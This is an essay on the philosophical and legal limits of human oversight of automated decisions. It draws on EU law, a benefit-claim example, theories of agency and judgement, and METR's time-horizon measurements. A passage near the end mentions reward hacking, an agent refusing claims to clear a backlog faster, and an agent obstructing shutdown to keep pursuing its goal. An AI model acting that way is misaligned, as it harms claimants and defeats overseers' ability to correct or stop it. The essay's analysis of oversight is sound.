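# Human Judgement, Computation and the Limits of Overseeing Automated Decisions

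## Automated decisions and the argument against full human oversight

Automated decision-making is the use of a computer system to make, or largely settle, a decision about a person or a case. Banks use it to grant or refuse loans, employers to sort job applications, and public authorities to work out who receives a benefit. Human oversight means that a person can monitor, correct or stop such a decision. European lawmakers in particular rely heavily on it, allowing a computer to do the work as long as a competent person is ready to intervene.

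Most critics of human oversight point to practical problems, such as overseers who lack time or training, or managers who dislike overrides. Some philosophers, legal scholars and organisation theorists argue that even in a well-run office, a human overseer cannot fully supervise an algorithm's decisions. Their reason is that human judgement and computation differ in kind, so more speed, data or skill on either side would not remove the difference. The conclusion does not follow from this difference alone. Much of the dispute is about which further premises the argument needs and whether there is good reason to accept them.

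### A disability claim that scores 0.31

In a hypothetical case, someone applies for a disability benefit. A model uses the file to estimate how likely the claim is to meet the legal conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The claim scores 0.31, below the office's threshold of 0.50, so the system proposes refusal. The file records ten hours of work a week, but these were unpaid help in a rehabilitation workshop. A caseworker sees the proposal and may override it.

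The case is awkward because the figure of ten hours in the file is accurate but doesn't necessarily show that the person is fit for work. Someone who helps out in a workshop for people in recovery may still be unable to hold an ordinary job.

An office could automate this decision in two very different ways. One is a hand-written rule system, in which officials and programmers write down the conditions (say, that anyone who works eight hours a week or more has no entitlement) and the computer applies them to each file. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU institutions' own use of personal data, points out in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that this takes no artificial intelligence. Australia's Robodebt scheme, one of the EDPS's examples, was a system of this kind. It matched tax records against the income that welfare recipients had reported, and a discrepancy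 often led to a debt notice. The rules in such a system can be stupid or unlawful, but someone who disputes a result can find the rule that produced it.

To build a learned model, a programmer chooses a general form of calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights, instead of writing the conditions. A training procedure then adjusts the weights until the outputs fit past cases as closely as possible. For the benefit office, those cases would be old claims and the decisions officials made on them. The score would therefore estimate what earlier officials would have decided, which is an estimate of entitlement only if they were usually right.

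The simplest such model multiplies each entry in the file by its weight, adds the results to get a total *z*, and converts that total into a score with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A score of 0.31 corresponds to a total of about −0.80. If training had given each weekly hour of work a weight of −0.09, the ten hours would contribute −0.90. Without them, the total would rise to +0.10 and the score to about 0.52, changing the proposal from refusal to approval. A caseworker could work this out with a pocket calculator in a minute. A deep neural network also uses weighted sums, but it passes the entries through many layers of them, often with millions of weights or more, and no single weight necessarily represents hours of work. The European Commission is presumably referring to such systems when it remarks on its page *AI Act* that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision.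 Its examples are a hiring decision and an application for a public benefit.

The label "AI" covers both expert systems, whose rules people write, and machine learning. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, lists types of AI systems for the bodies that certify them. Expert systems have one code on that list, and machine learning has others.

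### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers loosely use the metaphor of a loop to describe the overseer's position. "Human in the loop" can mean a worker who labels training data or a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes replacing the metaphor with a causal test. A person is in the loop, like a gate, if the process yields no decision without her contribution. She is on the loop, more like a switch, if the process yields decisions by default but she can prevent, modify or override them. If the decision takes effect without her and she has no way to change it, she is out of the loop in the ordinary sense of the phrase.

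Whether the caseworker is in, on or out of the loop depends on what happens if she does nothing. If refusal letters go out only after she signs them, she is in the loop. If they go out every Friday unless she holds one back, she is on the loop. If they go out overnight and she hears of a case only when a claimant complains, she is out of the loop for that decision, whatever her job title.

Baum and Laux further divide the on-the-loop position by when the overseer acts. A synchronous overseer watches the system run and can step in at once. An asynchronous one reads logs every day or week and adjusts how the system will treat later cases. An anticipatory overseer sets limits before the system acts and revises them with experience. They give the example of a car's emergency brake, which works too fast for any driver to correct, although a person can set the distance at which it triggers. Only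 the synchronous overseer can change a decision while the system is making it.

They also reserve the term "human oversight" for people on the loop who are prepared, and in a position, to reduce risk. This seems right, since a clerk who must click "approve" on every file but never reads any is in the loop without overseeing anything. They further claim that one person can be both in the loop and on it. By their own definitions, this is possible only for different parts of a process, because each part either reaches a decision without her or does not. The caseworker can be in the loop for the letter, which waits for her signature, and on the loop for the score, which appears without her and which she may overrule. Baum and Laux worry about people in this position, since someone who has to act for the system to function is partly a component of it and may lose the distance that oversight requires.

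Baum and Laux also ask whether the person could have reached the same view without the machine. A judge who weighs a risk score alongside her own reading of a case could have, but a clinician whose whole sense of a dangerous patient comes from years of using one warning system perhaps could not. They treat the difference as a matter of degree. In the benefit office, the worry would be that a caseworker has seen so many scores that ten recorded hours simply look like a weak claim to her.

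The philosophical argument applies whether the human overseer must approve a refusal before it takes effect or can step in to stop it. Either way, she has to decide whether the refusal should stand, and she needs a basis for deciding.

### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already applies to the case. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article, reproduced on GDPR.eu as *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by EU or national law. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, reads it as a general prohibition in the form of an individual right. A benefit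 office would most likely rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law. Such a law must contain safeguards, and the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* mentions a right to human intervention as a possible one. In the United Kingdom, Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22, according to EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*.

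Under guidelines from the European data protection authorities, as Levitina reports them, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if a person merely applies the computed result and signs off. To fall outside that category, the decision must involve a person who has the authority and competence to change the outcome and who considers other information besides the computed result.

The Court of Justice of the European Union closed a related loophole in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), on a reference from the administrative court in Wiesbaden. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, computes the probability that a person will meet future payments and passes the score to lenders. The Court held that computing the score is itself an automated decision where the lender draws strongly on it. A note by the law firm Noerr, *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score*, stresses how broadly the Court read the word "decision".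 According to the reasoning quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases, and treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in the law's protection of applicants.

The SCHUFA ruling does not automatically apply here, because that case involved three parties and the benefit office runs its model itself. Still, the ruling suggests that a court might want to know how often a score below 0.50 ends in refusal. If it nearly always does, the score of 0.31 may legally be the decision, and the caseworker's signature may be a formality.

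Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is more specific about oversight. It covers high-risk systems, which the Commission says include some used to control access to essential public services. According to the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14*, the provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it in any situation, and stop the system safely. The overseer must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output.

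Article 14 requires the provider to make the caseworker's oversight possible, but it places no duty on the caseworker herself. The authority that uses the system must ensure that she is competent, a duty that remains after this year's amendments, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, find this division unbalanced because the Act places responsibility mainly on providers, while the system's design and the setting in which people use it both contribute to automation bias.

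Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the starting date for uses such as benefit decisions from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems in service before the relevant date are exempt from the Act unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The benefit office could therefore have several years to comply, depending on when it introduced the model. Having a caseworker involved would not be enough to exempt it, because draft Commission guidelines, summarised in Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), state that human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class.

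According to Baum and Laux, the wording of Article 22 concerns whether a person was present, while Article 14 concerns whether she was effective. The guidelines on Article 22 already narrow that gap. For the philosophical argument, it matters more that Article 14 requires the overseer to be able to interpret outputs and know the system's limits, "as appropriate and proportionate", but not to be able to trace the grounds of every decision. So even a proof that nobody can supervise a model *fully* would not show that nobody can comply with the law.

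### The argument in five steps

Different authors give the argument different content, but they share a skeleton:

1. Human judgement has a feature F.
2. No computational process has F.
3. To supervise a decision fully is to assess it, and where necessary correct it, on its grounds.
4. Only what shares F with the process that made a decision can assess those grounds.
5. So full human supervision of computational decisions is impossible.

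F is a placeholder. Some authors take it to be intention, or the stake that a living thing has in its own survival. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith and the organisation theorists Christine Moser, Frank den Hond and Dirk Lindebaum take it to be judgement, in a demanding sense that calculation does not achieve. "Grounds" means whatever the decision is based on. In the benefit case, the grounds would be the entries that lowered the score and the way the model combined them, though the word could also mean the considerations that would justify a refusal. When people make decisions, the two are often the same, or at least we expect them to be.

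Most of the literature is about premises (1) and (2), but both can be true while (5) is false. A shopkeeper understands what money is for, cares whether customers pay her and answers for her prices, and her pocket calculator does none of these things. Despite this deep difference in kind, she can redo the sum on paper, find the digit she mistyped and correct the total, which is full supervision by the standard of premise (3). The argument therefore depends on premise (4), the linking premise, to connect the difference to supervision. Anyone who rejects (5) because of the calculator example must reject (4) as a general truth. A defender can reply that (4) holds only for some features or some decisions, but then she has to say which ones.

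Premise (3) is just as necessary. Even if the caseworker cannot assess the model's grounds, she might still be able to compare its results with the right answers, for instance by deciding a batch of claims herself and seeing where the model decided differently. If that counted as full supervision, full supervision would be possible. It is impossible only if it requires assessing the model's grounds. That requirement is a choice about what to call full supervision, and it needs its own justification. One possible justification is that a claimant is entitled to have someone consider *why* the office is refusing her.

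The wording of (4) also matters. If it were shortened to "only what shares F can assess those grounds", it would seem to favour the caseworker, who has F by (1). The conclusion follows only if (4) means that she can assess the model's grounds only if she and the model are alike in respect of F. She has F by (1) and the model lacks it by (2), so she cannot assess the grounds, and by (3) she cannot supervise the decision fully. In this form the argument is valid, but it implies that she fails because she has a capacity the model lacks, and it is hard to see why an extra capacity should stop her from assessing the grounds.

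### What machines lack and what humans cannot reach

That oddity shows that two arguments share the same structure. One rests on something the machine lacks. Its best defence against the objection just raised is to place the failure in the decision instead of the caseworker. On this view, a process without judgement has only causes and no grounds of the right sort, so she has nothing to assess. If she then checks the workshop hours and grants the benefit, she has made the first decision in the case, not supervised someone else's. This position is coherent but much less alarming than it first sounds, because the claimant gets her benefit whether the caseworker is supervising a decision or making a new one, provided that she takes up the file.

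In the other version of the argument, premises (1) and (2) are reversed. The model has a feature G that human minds lack and cannot access, perhaps a way of representing claims that no human concept captures. Fazi's work on opacity makes an argument of this kind. The linking premise is far more natural here, because it is easy to see how lacking something could stop a person from assessing a decision that depends on it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a related point in a 1983 article that the EDPS quotes. She observed that firms install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to monitor it. The operator cannot check in real time that the computer follows its rules correctly, and can only judge indirectly whether its decisions are acceptable. But part of this obstacle is a lack of time, which is a matter of circumstance. To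 establish a difference in kind, one would have to show that the operator would fail even with unlimited time.

Both versions could be true of one model, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. When the caseworker sees at a glance that workshop help is not employment, the example supports the view that the model lacks something, but not the view that its workings are beyond her understanding. If anything, it is evidence against the second view, because she has just found and corrected the fault. Writers who treat the two versions as one can make the case against oversight look stronger than either version justifies.

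Premise (2) covers every computational process, including those nobody has built, but most of the available evidence is about particular systems. The invented model went wrong because it had a field for hours and none for what the hours were. If it had that field, or if a language model read the workshop's letter, this mistake might well disappear. Such failures support a weaker premise, that no system now in use has F, and a weaker conclusion, that nobody can fully supervise these systems *now*. The weaker argument is just as valid, and it may matter as much to the claimant as the strong one. But it doesn't establish a difference in kind, and it would no longer hold once a system with F came into use. To show that no possible computer has F, one has to argue from what computation is. For the version about human reach, one has to show that no training or explanatory tool could ever bring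 the model's grounds within a person's grasp, and the failure of today's tools is poor evidence for that.

Many well-known failures of oversight do not bear on the strong argument. The EDPS cites four conditions for effective oversight from an interdisciplinary study by Sterz and colleagues: the overseer needs means to intervene, relevant information, the agency to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the role. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three groups by data such as age, education and work history. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and unclear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Robodebt, staff processed debt notices without proper review under targets that rewarded volume. Both cases failed to meet at least one of the four conditions,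 and an employer could have fixed that. The strong argument is that a caseworker would fall short even if all four were met and she had an afternoon for the file, a good explanation tool and a manager who backed her.

### Four forms of supervision

The loop vocabulary describes the caseworker's position relative to the decision. She or her employer can act from that position in at least four ways, and people commonly call all of them "supervision".

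*Following* a decision means tracing the grounds for it. The caseworker asks what lowered the score to 0.31, finds that it was the ten hours, learns that they were unpaid workshop help, and corrects the result for that reason. She could do this by hand with the simple weighted sum described earlier.

*Checking* is testing a system's results, regardless of how it produced them. An official might decide fifty claims without seeing the model's scores and then compare her decisions with the model's, or her office might count how many refusals tribunals overturn on appeal. Checking needs some idea of the right answer that does not come from the model. It also tends to be more informative about a batch of decisions than about a single one, so a model that does well on fifty claims may still be wrong about the next one.

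*Bounding* means limiting what the system may do. The office could let the model grant claims and leave every refusal to a person, or it could send any file that mentions rehabilitation to a caseworker without a score. The anticipatory mode in Baum and Laux is close to this. To separate it from ordinary design, they add the condition that people can inspect how the live system behaves and change the limits. They think this mode may still work for systems that operate too quickly and at too large a scale for people to react to single decisions.

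*Institutional supervision* means governing a system's use through an organisation. It covers whether the office should score disability claims at all, who reviews the pattern of refusals, and who can withdraw the model. Baum and Laux describe such layers, with separate people watching individual decisions, aggregate behaviour and legal compliance. Green, a critic of policies that rely on human overseers, would go further. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, reports his proposal that institutions should have to justify and evaluate a system, and then submit it to democratic review and approval.

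Premise (3) equates full supervision with following plus the power to correct. The conclusion in (5) is therefore about following, and a person can accept it and still check, limit and govern the model. To extend the conclusion to those forms of oversight, a defender has to show that they depend on following. Perhaps nobody can set sensible limits on a model without some understanding of why it fails. Alternatively, the defender can argue that, whatever the error rate, a claimant is owed a person who has weighed the grounds for refusing her in particular.

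## Whether a computing system acts

In the five-step argument, F stands for whatever human judgement has and computation lacks. One candidate is agency, the capacity to act. If events merely happen in a computing system, without the system doing anything, then the model in the benefit office did not decide to propose a refusal, and the caseworker made the only decision in the case. But philosophers disagree about what agency requires, and three well-known accounts lead to different conclusions about whether the same machine acts.

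### Acting for a reason

*Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology*, a book chapter about algorithms and autonomy, summarises the standard account of agency as the view that agency involves intentional action and its causes, and cites the philosopher Donald Davidson for a classic version. G. E. M. Anscombe had laid the groundwork for this account in *Intention* (1957), where she identified intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the person's reason. A sneeze has a cause, but it makes no sense to ask what someone hoped to achieve by it.

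For both philosophers, an action is intentional only under a description. Suppose the caseworker signs the refusal letter, and in doing so writes her name, refuses a claim and deprives someone of money that the law grants. These are three descriptions of one event. She intends the first two but not the third, because she believes that the claimant is fit for work. On Davidson's view she is still the agent of the deprivation, because what she did was intentional under *some* description, and an event that is intentional under no description is nobody's action. Davidson also held that a reason explains an action only if the reason caused the action. If the caseworker could have cited the ten hours of work but really refused because she wanted a clear desk by Friday, the ten hours were not her reason.

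The ten hours caused the model's low score. For them to be the model's *reason*, it would have to believe something about the claimant and want something that a refusal would serve. It is not obvious how a weighted sum of file entries could contain a belief or a desire. On this account, the score is an event but not an action. The refusal is an action, performed by the caseworker or, if the letters go out overnight, by the people who arranged that.

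This does not exclude machines by definition, because a computer with beliefs and wants would qualify. Davidson argued in "Rational Animals" (1982) that nobody can have beliefs without language. That excludes dogs and small babies, which many readers take as a sign that the requirement is too strict. Fritz, Brandt and colleagues, in *Moral agency without responsibility*, would reserve the word "agent" for humans. They accept that computers have morally significant effects, but think that describing people and software in the same terms obscures human responsibility.

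### Acting to stay alive

In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue that all living things, including bacteria, have agency and that no machine does. They define agency as a living system's ability to initiate actions according to its own internal norms.

The norms come from how an organism is put together. A cell makes the enzymes that run its chemistry, and that chemistry supplies the material for more enzymes. Each working part helps to produce other parts and depends on them to exist, a pattern that biologists call organisational closure. A candle flame also keeps going for a while, but it doesn't make its own components. If the cell's cycle of production stops, the cell dies, so some things are good or bad for it whether or not it is aware of them, whereas a machine has only the purposes that people give it.

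To show that no algorithm could do what organisms do, Jaeger and colleagues argue from relevance. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

- An organism lives in a "large world", where indefinitely many things might matter and most cues are ambiguous.
- Before it can solve a problem by following rules, it has to settle what the problem is and which features bear on it. Even a rule of thumb presupposes this, because someone must first recognise the kind of situation that the rule fits.
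- Nobody can completely formalise this selection of what matters, which they call relevance realisation.
- An algorithm works only in a "small world", a frame that a programmer has already formalised, directly or indirectly.
- Organisms nevertheless manage to pick out what matters.
- So what they do is not an algorithmic process, and no algorithm can capture all of it.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that nobody can formalise the selection of relevant features, which they defend in three ways. First, nobody can list in advance everything that might turn out to be relevant. Second, relevant things share no property across situations, so no general definition picks them out. Third, if a program treated choosing relevant features as another optimisation problem, it would need a set of candidate features for that problem, then another set for choosing those, without end.

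The benefit case illustrates the argument. The model had no field for the kind of work, so no calculation in it could have revealed that a rehabilitation workshop differs from a job. Only someone outside the model could notice that whoever set it up had framed the problem badly.

### Does "not listed in advance" mean "not computable"?

The argument is much weaker in the step from "nobody can write down beforehand what will matter" to "no computation can pick out what matters". Nobody can list all the prime numbers, yet a program of a few lines can test any whole number for primality, given enough time. Jaeger and colleagues could answer that primes share a definition and relevant features don't, but a computation doesn't need a shared definition. For any finite collection of cases, however unrelated, some program gives the right answer to each, if only by looking it up in a table. An organism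 whose senses distinguish finitely many situations meets finitely many of them in its life. A program with a suitable response to each one therefore exists mathematically, although nobody could have written it beforehand.

Such a table would explain nothing about the organism, but it is enough to show that the inference fails as it stands. Jaeger and colleagues can reply that they allow algorithms to imitate relevance realisation and deny only that an algorithm can capture the whole process. They even hold that if organisms are not completely formalisable, it no longer makes sense to ask whether they are computable. But then the argument places no clear limit on what a computer can *do*. If software reliably noticed rehabilitation workshops, it would probably matter little to a benefit office that the software was only imitating relevance realisation.

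The regress argument also has a gap. If choosing what matters always required an earlier choice, organisms could never start choosing, yet they do. By Jaeger and colleagues' own account, evolution stops the regress in the bacterium. Many generations of trial and error left it with a habit of changing how often it turns, which takes it towards sugar and away from poison. It never considers which features are relevant. So the regress shows that explicit reasoning can't settle every question of relevance, but a mechanism shaped by past successes and failures can settle the rest, and machine training also shapes mechanisms this way.

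They draw further support from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no algorithmic model can completely capture a system with this kind of closure. His claim is also disputed. Mossio, Longo and Stewart's 2009 paper, "A computable expression of closure to efficient causation", proposes such an expression for Rosen's version of closure.

Jaeger and colleagues anticipate the objection from learned models and maintain that a programmer still supplies the frame, even if indirectly, as in unsupervised learning, where a system finds patterns in unlabelled data. Whether this is right depends on what counts as a frame. If it means a list of relevant features, programmers do not supply one for many learned models. A language model that reads the workshop's letter can respond to the words "unpaid" and "rehabilitation" although no programmer entered them as factors in disability claims.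 If the frame is instead the form of the input, the general architecture and the training objective, then the model does get its frame from outside, but a bacterium also starts life with receptors and a genetic code that it did not choose.

The remaining difference is that the bacterium has something at stake. Jaeger and colleagues tie relevance to goals, and goals to the risk of dying. In their account, nothing can be relevant to a system that wants nothing. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), an earlier essay by Jaeger alone, argues that the architecture of these models is too "flat" for the circular organisation of living things, however large the model. This premise does apply to learned models, but it is a claim about self-maintenance, and the argument from relevance adds little to it.

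### When behaviour is enough

Other philosophers require much less of an agent. Daniel Dennett described the intentional stance, in which we predict what something will do by working out which beliefs and goals it ought to have and assuming that it will act rationally on them. He held that having beliefs and goals is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. One of his standard examples was a chess computer, whose next move is far easier to predict by asking what a good player would do than by tracing its circuits. Jaeger and colleagues object that this only treats things as if they were agents. Dennett would reply that when such predictions are reliable, there is no real difference between being an agent and behaving as if one were.

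In 2004, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed that an agent must interact with its environment, be able to change its state without an outside prompt, and be able to adapt by changing the rules by which it responds. They added that whether a system meets these criteria depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the features that an observer takes into account. Suppose the benefit office retrains its model every month on new decisions. An official who sees only files and scores sees the model's rules change with experience, while an engineer who also sees the training code sees one fixed procedure for adjusting weights. The model adapts at the official's level but not at the engineer's, and for Floridi and Sanders there is no further question of whether it really adapts.

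Floridi has since argued that AI separates agency from intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of a lecture by him, describes systems that act effectively and solve problems without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. Carrigan (2023), in *The unintelligent agency of generative AI*, finds Floridi's slogan catchy but objects that ChatGPT is not a free-standing system. The objection is fair, particularly for training, where people's ratings of ChatGPT's answers guided much of the improvement.

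### Five systems compared

| System | Intentional account | Organisational account | Minimal accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | Barely, for Dennett; no, for Floridi and Sanders |
| Bacterium | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chess program | Doubtful | No | Yes, for Dennett; only if it learns, for Floridi and Sanders |
| Company | Yes, at least through its members | No, though it comes close | Yes |
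| Language-model agent | Disputed | No | Yes |

A plain thermostat changes state only when the temperature does, so it lacks the independence that Floridi and Sanders require of an agent. Dennett would let us say that it "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees, but this adds nothing that we couldn't read off the dial. We explain a chess program's moves by purposes, such as protecting the queen, but it is hard to credit the program with beliefs about anything beyond the board.

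The company is awkward for the organisational account. It recruits people to replace those who leave, earns the money that pays for the work that earns the money, and can go bankrupt. Jaeger and colleagues count economies among the systems that anticipate the future, and they class societies with organisms as "complex" in Rosen's sense, yet they reserve true agency for organisms. They need a reason for excluding the company that isn't simply that it is not an organism. On the intentional account it fares better, since a board can raise prices in order to pay off a debt and record that reason in its minutes. (Whether the company acts in its own right or only through its members is an old dispute.)

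A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to work through many steps towards a goal someone has typed in. Its weights usually stay the same while it works, but its notes and earlier results change how it responds, so it appears to the user to adapt. Unlike the chess program, it can answer Anscombe's question "Why?" in fluent sentences. Davidson's condition that the stated reason must also have produced the step is harder to meet. Even if the agent met it, a sceptic could deny that the agent's words express a belief.

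### What METR's time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of the length of tasks such agents can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert typically takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of about 110 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reported that by May 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks.

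The 16-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent worked alone, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human experts lack the background that an employee would have, which probably makes the tasks look longer than they would be at work. Nearly all of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites internal data from OpenAI and Google that put horizons on real work far lower.

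The scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double was much less affected.

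Even with these caveats, the figure is good evidence of agency on the minimal accounts, because finishing a long task takes sustained, goal-directed behaviour that adjusts to setbacks. It is only indirect evidence on the intentional account. An agent that debugs a program for hours behaves as though it had a plan, but the figure can't show whether it has reasons. On the organisational account the figure is irrelevant, because a system could do a year's work in an afternoon without having anything at stake.

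A long horizon also doesn't refute the claim that algorithms can't frame problems, because METR's staff had already framed these tasks and defined success. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing that claim because it included more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that models had to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

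Jaeger and colleagues could fairly cite the evaluation result as support for their view, since designing a useful test means deciding what is worth testing. But the result could also come from how developers train models. They rely largely on reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer, so models get less effective training in tasks where success is hard to define. If that explains the gap, the gap could close. One round of tests isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

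### Does the difference depend on the definition?

The table could suggest that the difference in kind is only a matter of definition, since no present computer has agency if it is defined by self-maintenance, but many do if it is defined by adaptive behaviour. Premise (2), that no computational process has F, would then record a choice of words. The same objection applies to those who say that machines can be agents. Wong (2025) complains that writers on artificial agents, including Floridi, give ethical and practical reasons for treating machines as agents but assume that artificial agency is possible.

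The usual reply is that we have a purpose in asking who acted, often to find out who is responsible, and that only some definitions serve that purpose. This is reasonable, but it doesn't help the organisational account, because self-maintenance is neither enough for responsibility, at least as we ordinarily assign it, nor necessary for it. Jaeger and colleagues count a bacterium as an agent, but nobody blames it for an infection, and courts often fine companies, which are not organisms. The intentional account fits the purpose much better, because responsibility has a good deal to do with reasons. But choosing that definition doesn't settle whether a computer could act for reasons.

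Minimal accounts may be more useful to someone who has to keep a system under control. Floridi and Sanders propose that we monitor and modify a harmful artificial agent, disconnect it or delete it, rather than hold it responsible as we would a person.

### Supervising something that wants nothing

Suppose Jaeger and colleagues are right that the benefit model has no ends of its own. This should make the caseworker's job easier. A junior official may want to go home early, hide a mistake or please a manager who likes refusals, and whoever supervises him has to allow for that. The model has no interest in the outcome and puts up no fight when she overrides it. If F is agency in this sense, the linking premise implies that she cannot assess the grounds of the model's decision because it lacks interests like hers. Yet such interests are one of the things that make *human* decisions hard to assess.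 (Whether a system that doesn't care about the outcome can judge a case well is a separate matter.)

A system can still frustrate its overseer without wanting anything. METR's reviewers check test runs for reward hacking, in which an agent earns a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. In the benefit office, an agent told to reduce the backlog might propose refusals because a refusal closes a file faster than an enquiry to the workshop. The goal would have come from the office, but that would not help the claimant. Although it isn't alive, an agent might even obstruct attempts to switch it off if it needs to keep running to reach its goal.

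## Judgement, calculation and the use of rules

Critics of oversight can choose judgement instead of agency as the feature F that people have and computers lack. Judgement here means deciding what a particular case calls for when no rule settles it. The caseworker uses judgement when she discounts the ten hours in the workshop, even if she couldn't cite a regulation for doing so.

### Why rules need something besides rules

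In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant described judgement as the ability to tell whether a particular case falls under a rule, and asked whether further rules could teach it. Suppose someone knows a rule but not whether it covers a given case. We can give her a second rule for applying the first, but she then has to tell whether the second rule covers the case. If that always takes another rule, she will never finish. People do apply rules, so at some point they must apply one without consulting another. Kant concluded that judgement is a talent that people can practise but cannot acquire from instructions. He thought a doctor or a judge could know every rule of the profession and still misapply them.

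The same regress arises in the benefit office. Under the hand-written rule, anyone who works eight hours a week or more has no entitlement. The claimant's file records ten hours, but someone has to decide whether unpaid help in a workshop is *work*. The office could define work as activity that an employer would normally pay for. Employers do pay people to sand chairs, as the claimant does, but perhaps not at his pace and with a therapist in the room. So the office adds that activity with a mainly therapeutic purpose doesn't count. But the workshop, which began as therapy, now sells its chairs to a waiting list of customers, so whoever handles the claim must still decide what the main purpose is.

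Each added rule may be sensible and settle hundreds of files. The regress shows only that somebody or something must eventually apply a rule without a further rule for how to apply it. It does not identify any question that rules cannot cover, because an office can always write a rule for a question once it has come up.

When a computer is used, it is easy to miss where the judgement was made. A program needs no guidance to compare 10 with 8, but it can do so only because a clerk entered the workshop hours in the field for work. By entering them there, the clerk made the decisive judgement in the case, perhaps without noticing.

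Ludwig Wittgenstein found the same difficulty in rules that look clear. In his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a pupil learns to continue a series by adding two. He continues correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012, and insists that he is going on as before. All the teacher's examples were below 1,000, so they fit both his way of continuing and hers. She can explain what she meant, but he can misunderstand the explanation too. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation of it, and that we see it in what people do. Training and shared practice lead people to go on in the same way, and someone who has run out of justifications can only say that this is what she does.

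The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a more limited claim. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle or a child's electric toy car. General words have a core of settled meaning and a fringe where their application is uncertain, a feature Hart called open texture. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided what they want in cases they never imagined. In the case of the toy car, someone must choose between a quiet park and the children's fun. Hart added that rules of interpretation don't remove the uncertainty, because they too consist of general words that need interpreting.

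Hart's version suits a benefit office because it leaves plenty of routine work that officials, or computers, can do more or less mechanically. But it can be hard to tell which cases are routine. Lon Fuller, replying in 1958 to an earlier statement of Hart's view, asked whether the park rule would keep out a working army truck that local patriots wanted to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is ordinarily a vehicle, but it is unclear whether the rule is meant to cover it. Similarly, the ten hours in the workshop look like a standard case of work on paper, so an office that sent only doubtful files to a caseworker might never send this one.

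### Brains and learned models

Kant's regress can't by itself prove that computers are unable to judge, because it applies equally to brains. In both neurons and transistors, the regress is ended by a physical process, not by a further rule. If such a process were enough for judgement, a pocket calculator would be able to judge. Anyone who says it isn't enough, and that brains can judge but computers can't, has to explain what else a brain contributes.

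One answer is that a person, unlike a circuit, can make a mistake by a standard she herself accepts. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) gives this answer some support by arguing that a calculator's physical workings do not settle which function it computes. If a worn part makes it print the wrong sum, we call this a malfunction only because we know what the designer intended. But Kripke also argued that nothing in a person's past behaviour or brain settles whether she means addition or some odd function that has matched it so far. His solution appealed to her community, which corrects her when she goes wrong and accepts her as someone who adds. The question then becomes whether a machine could take part in such a practice, and the regress cannot settle that.

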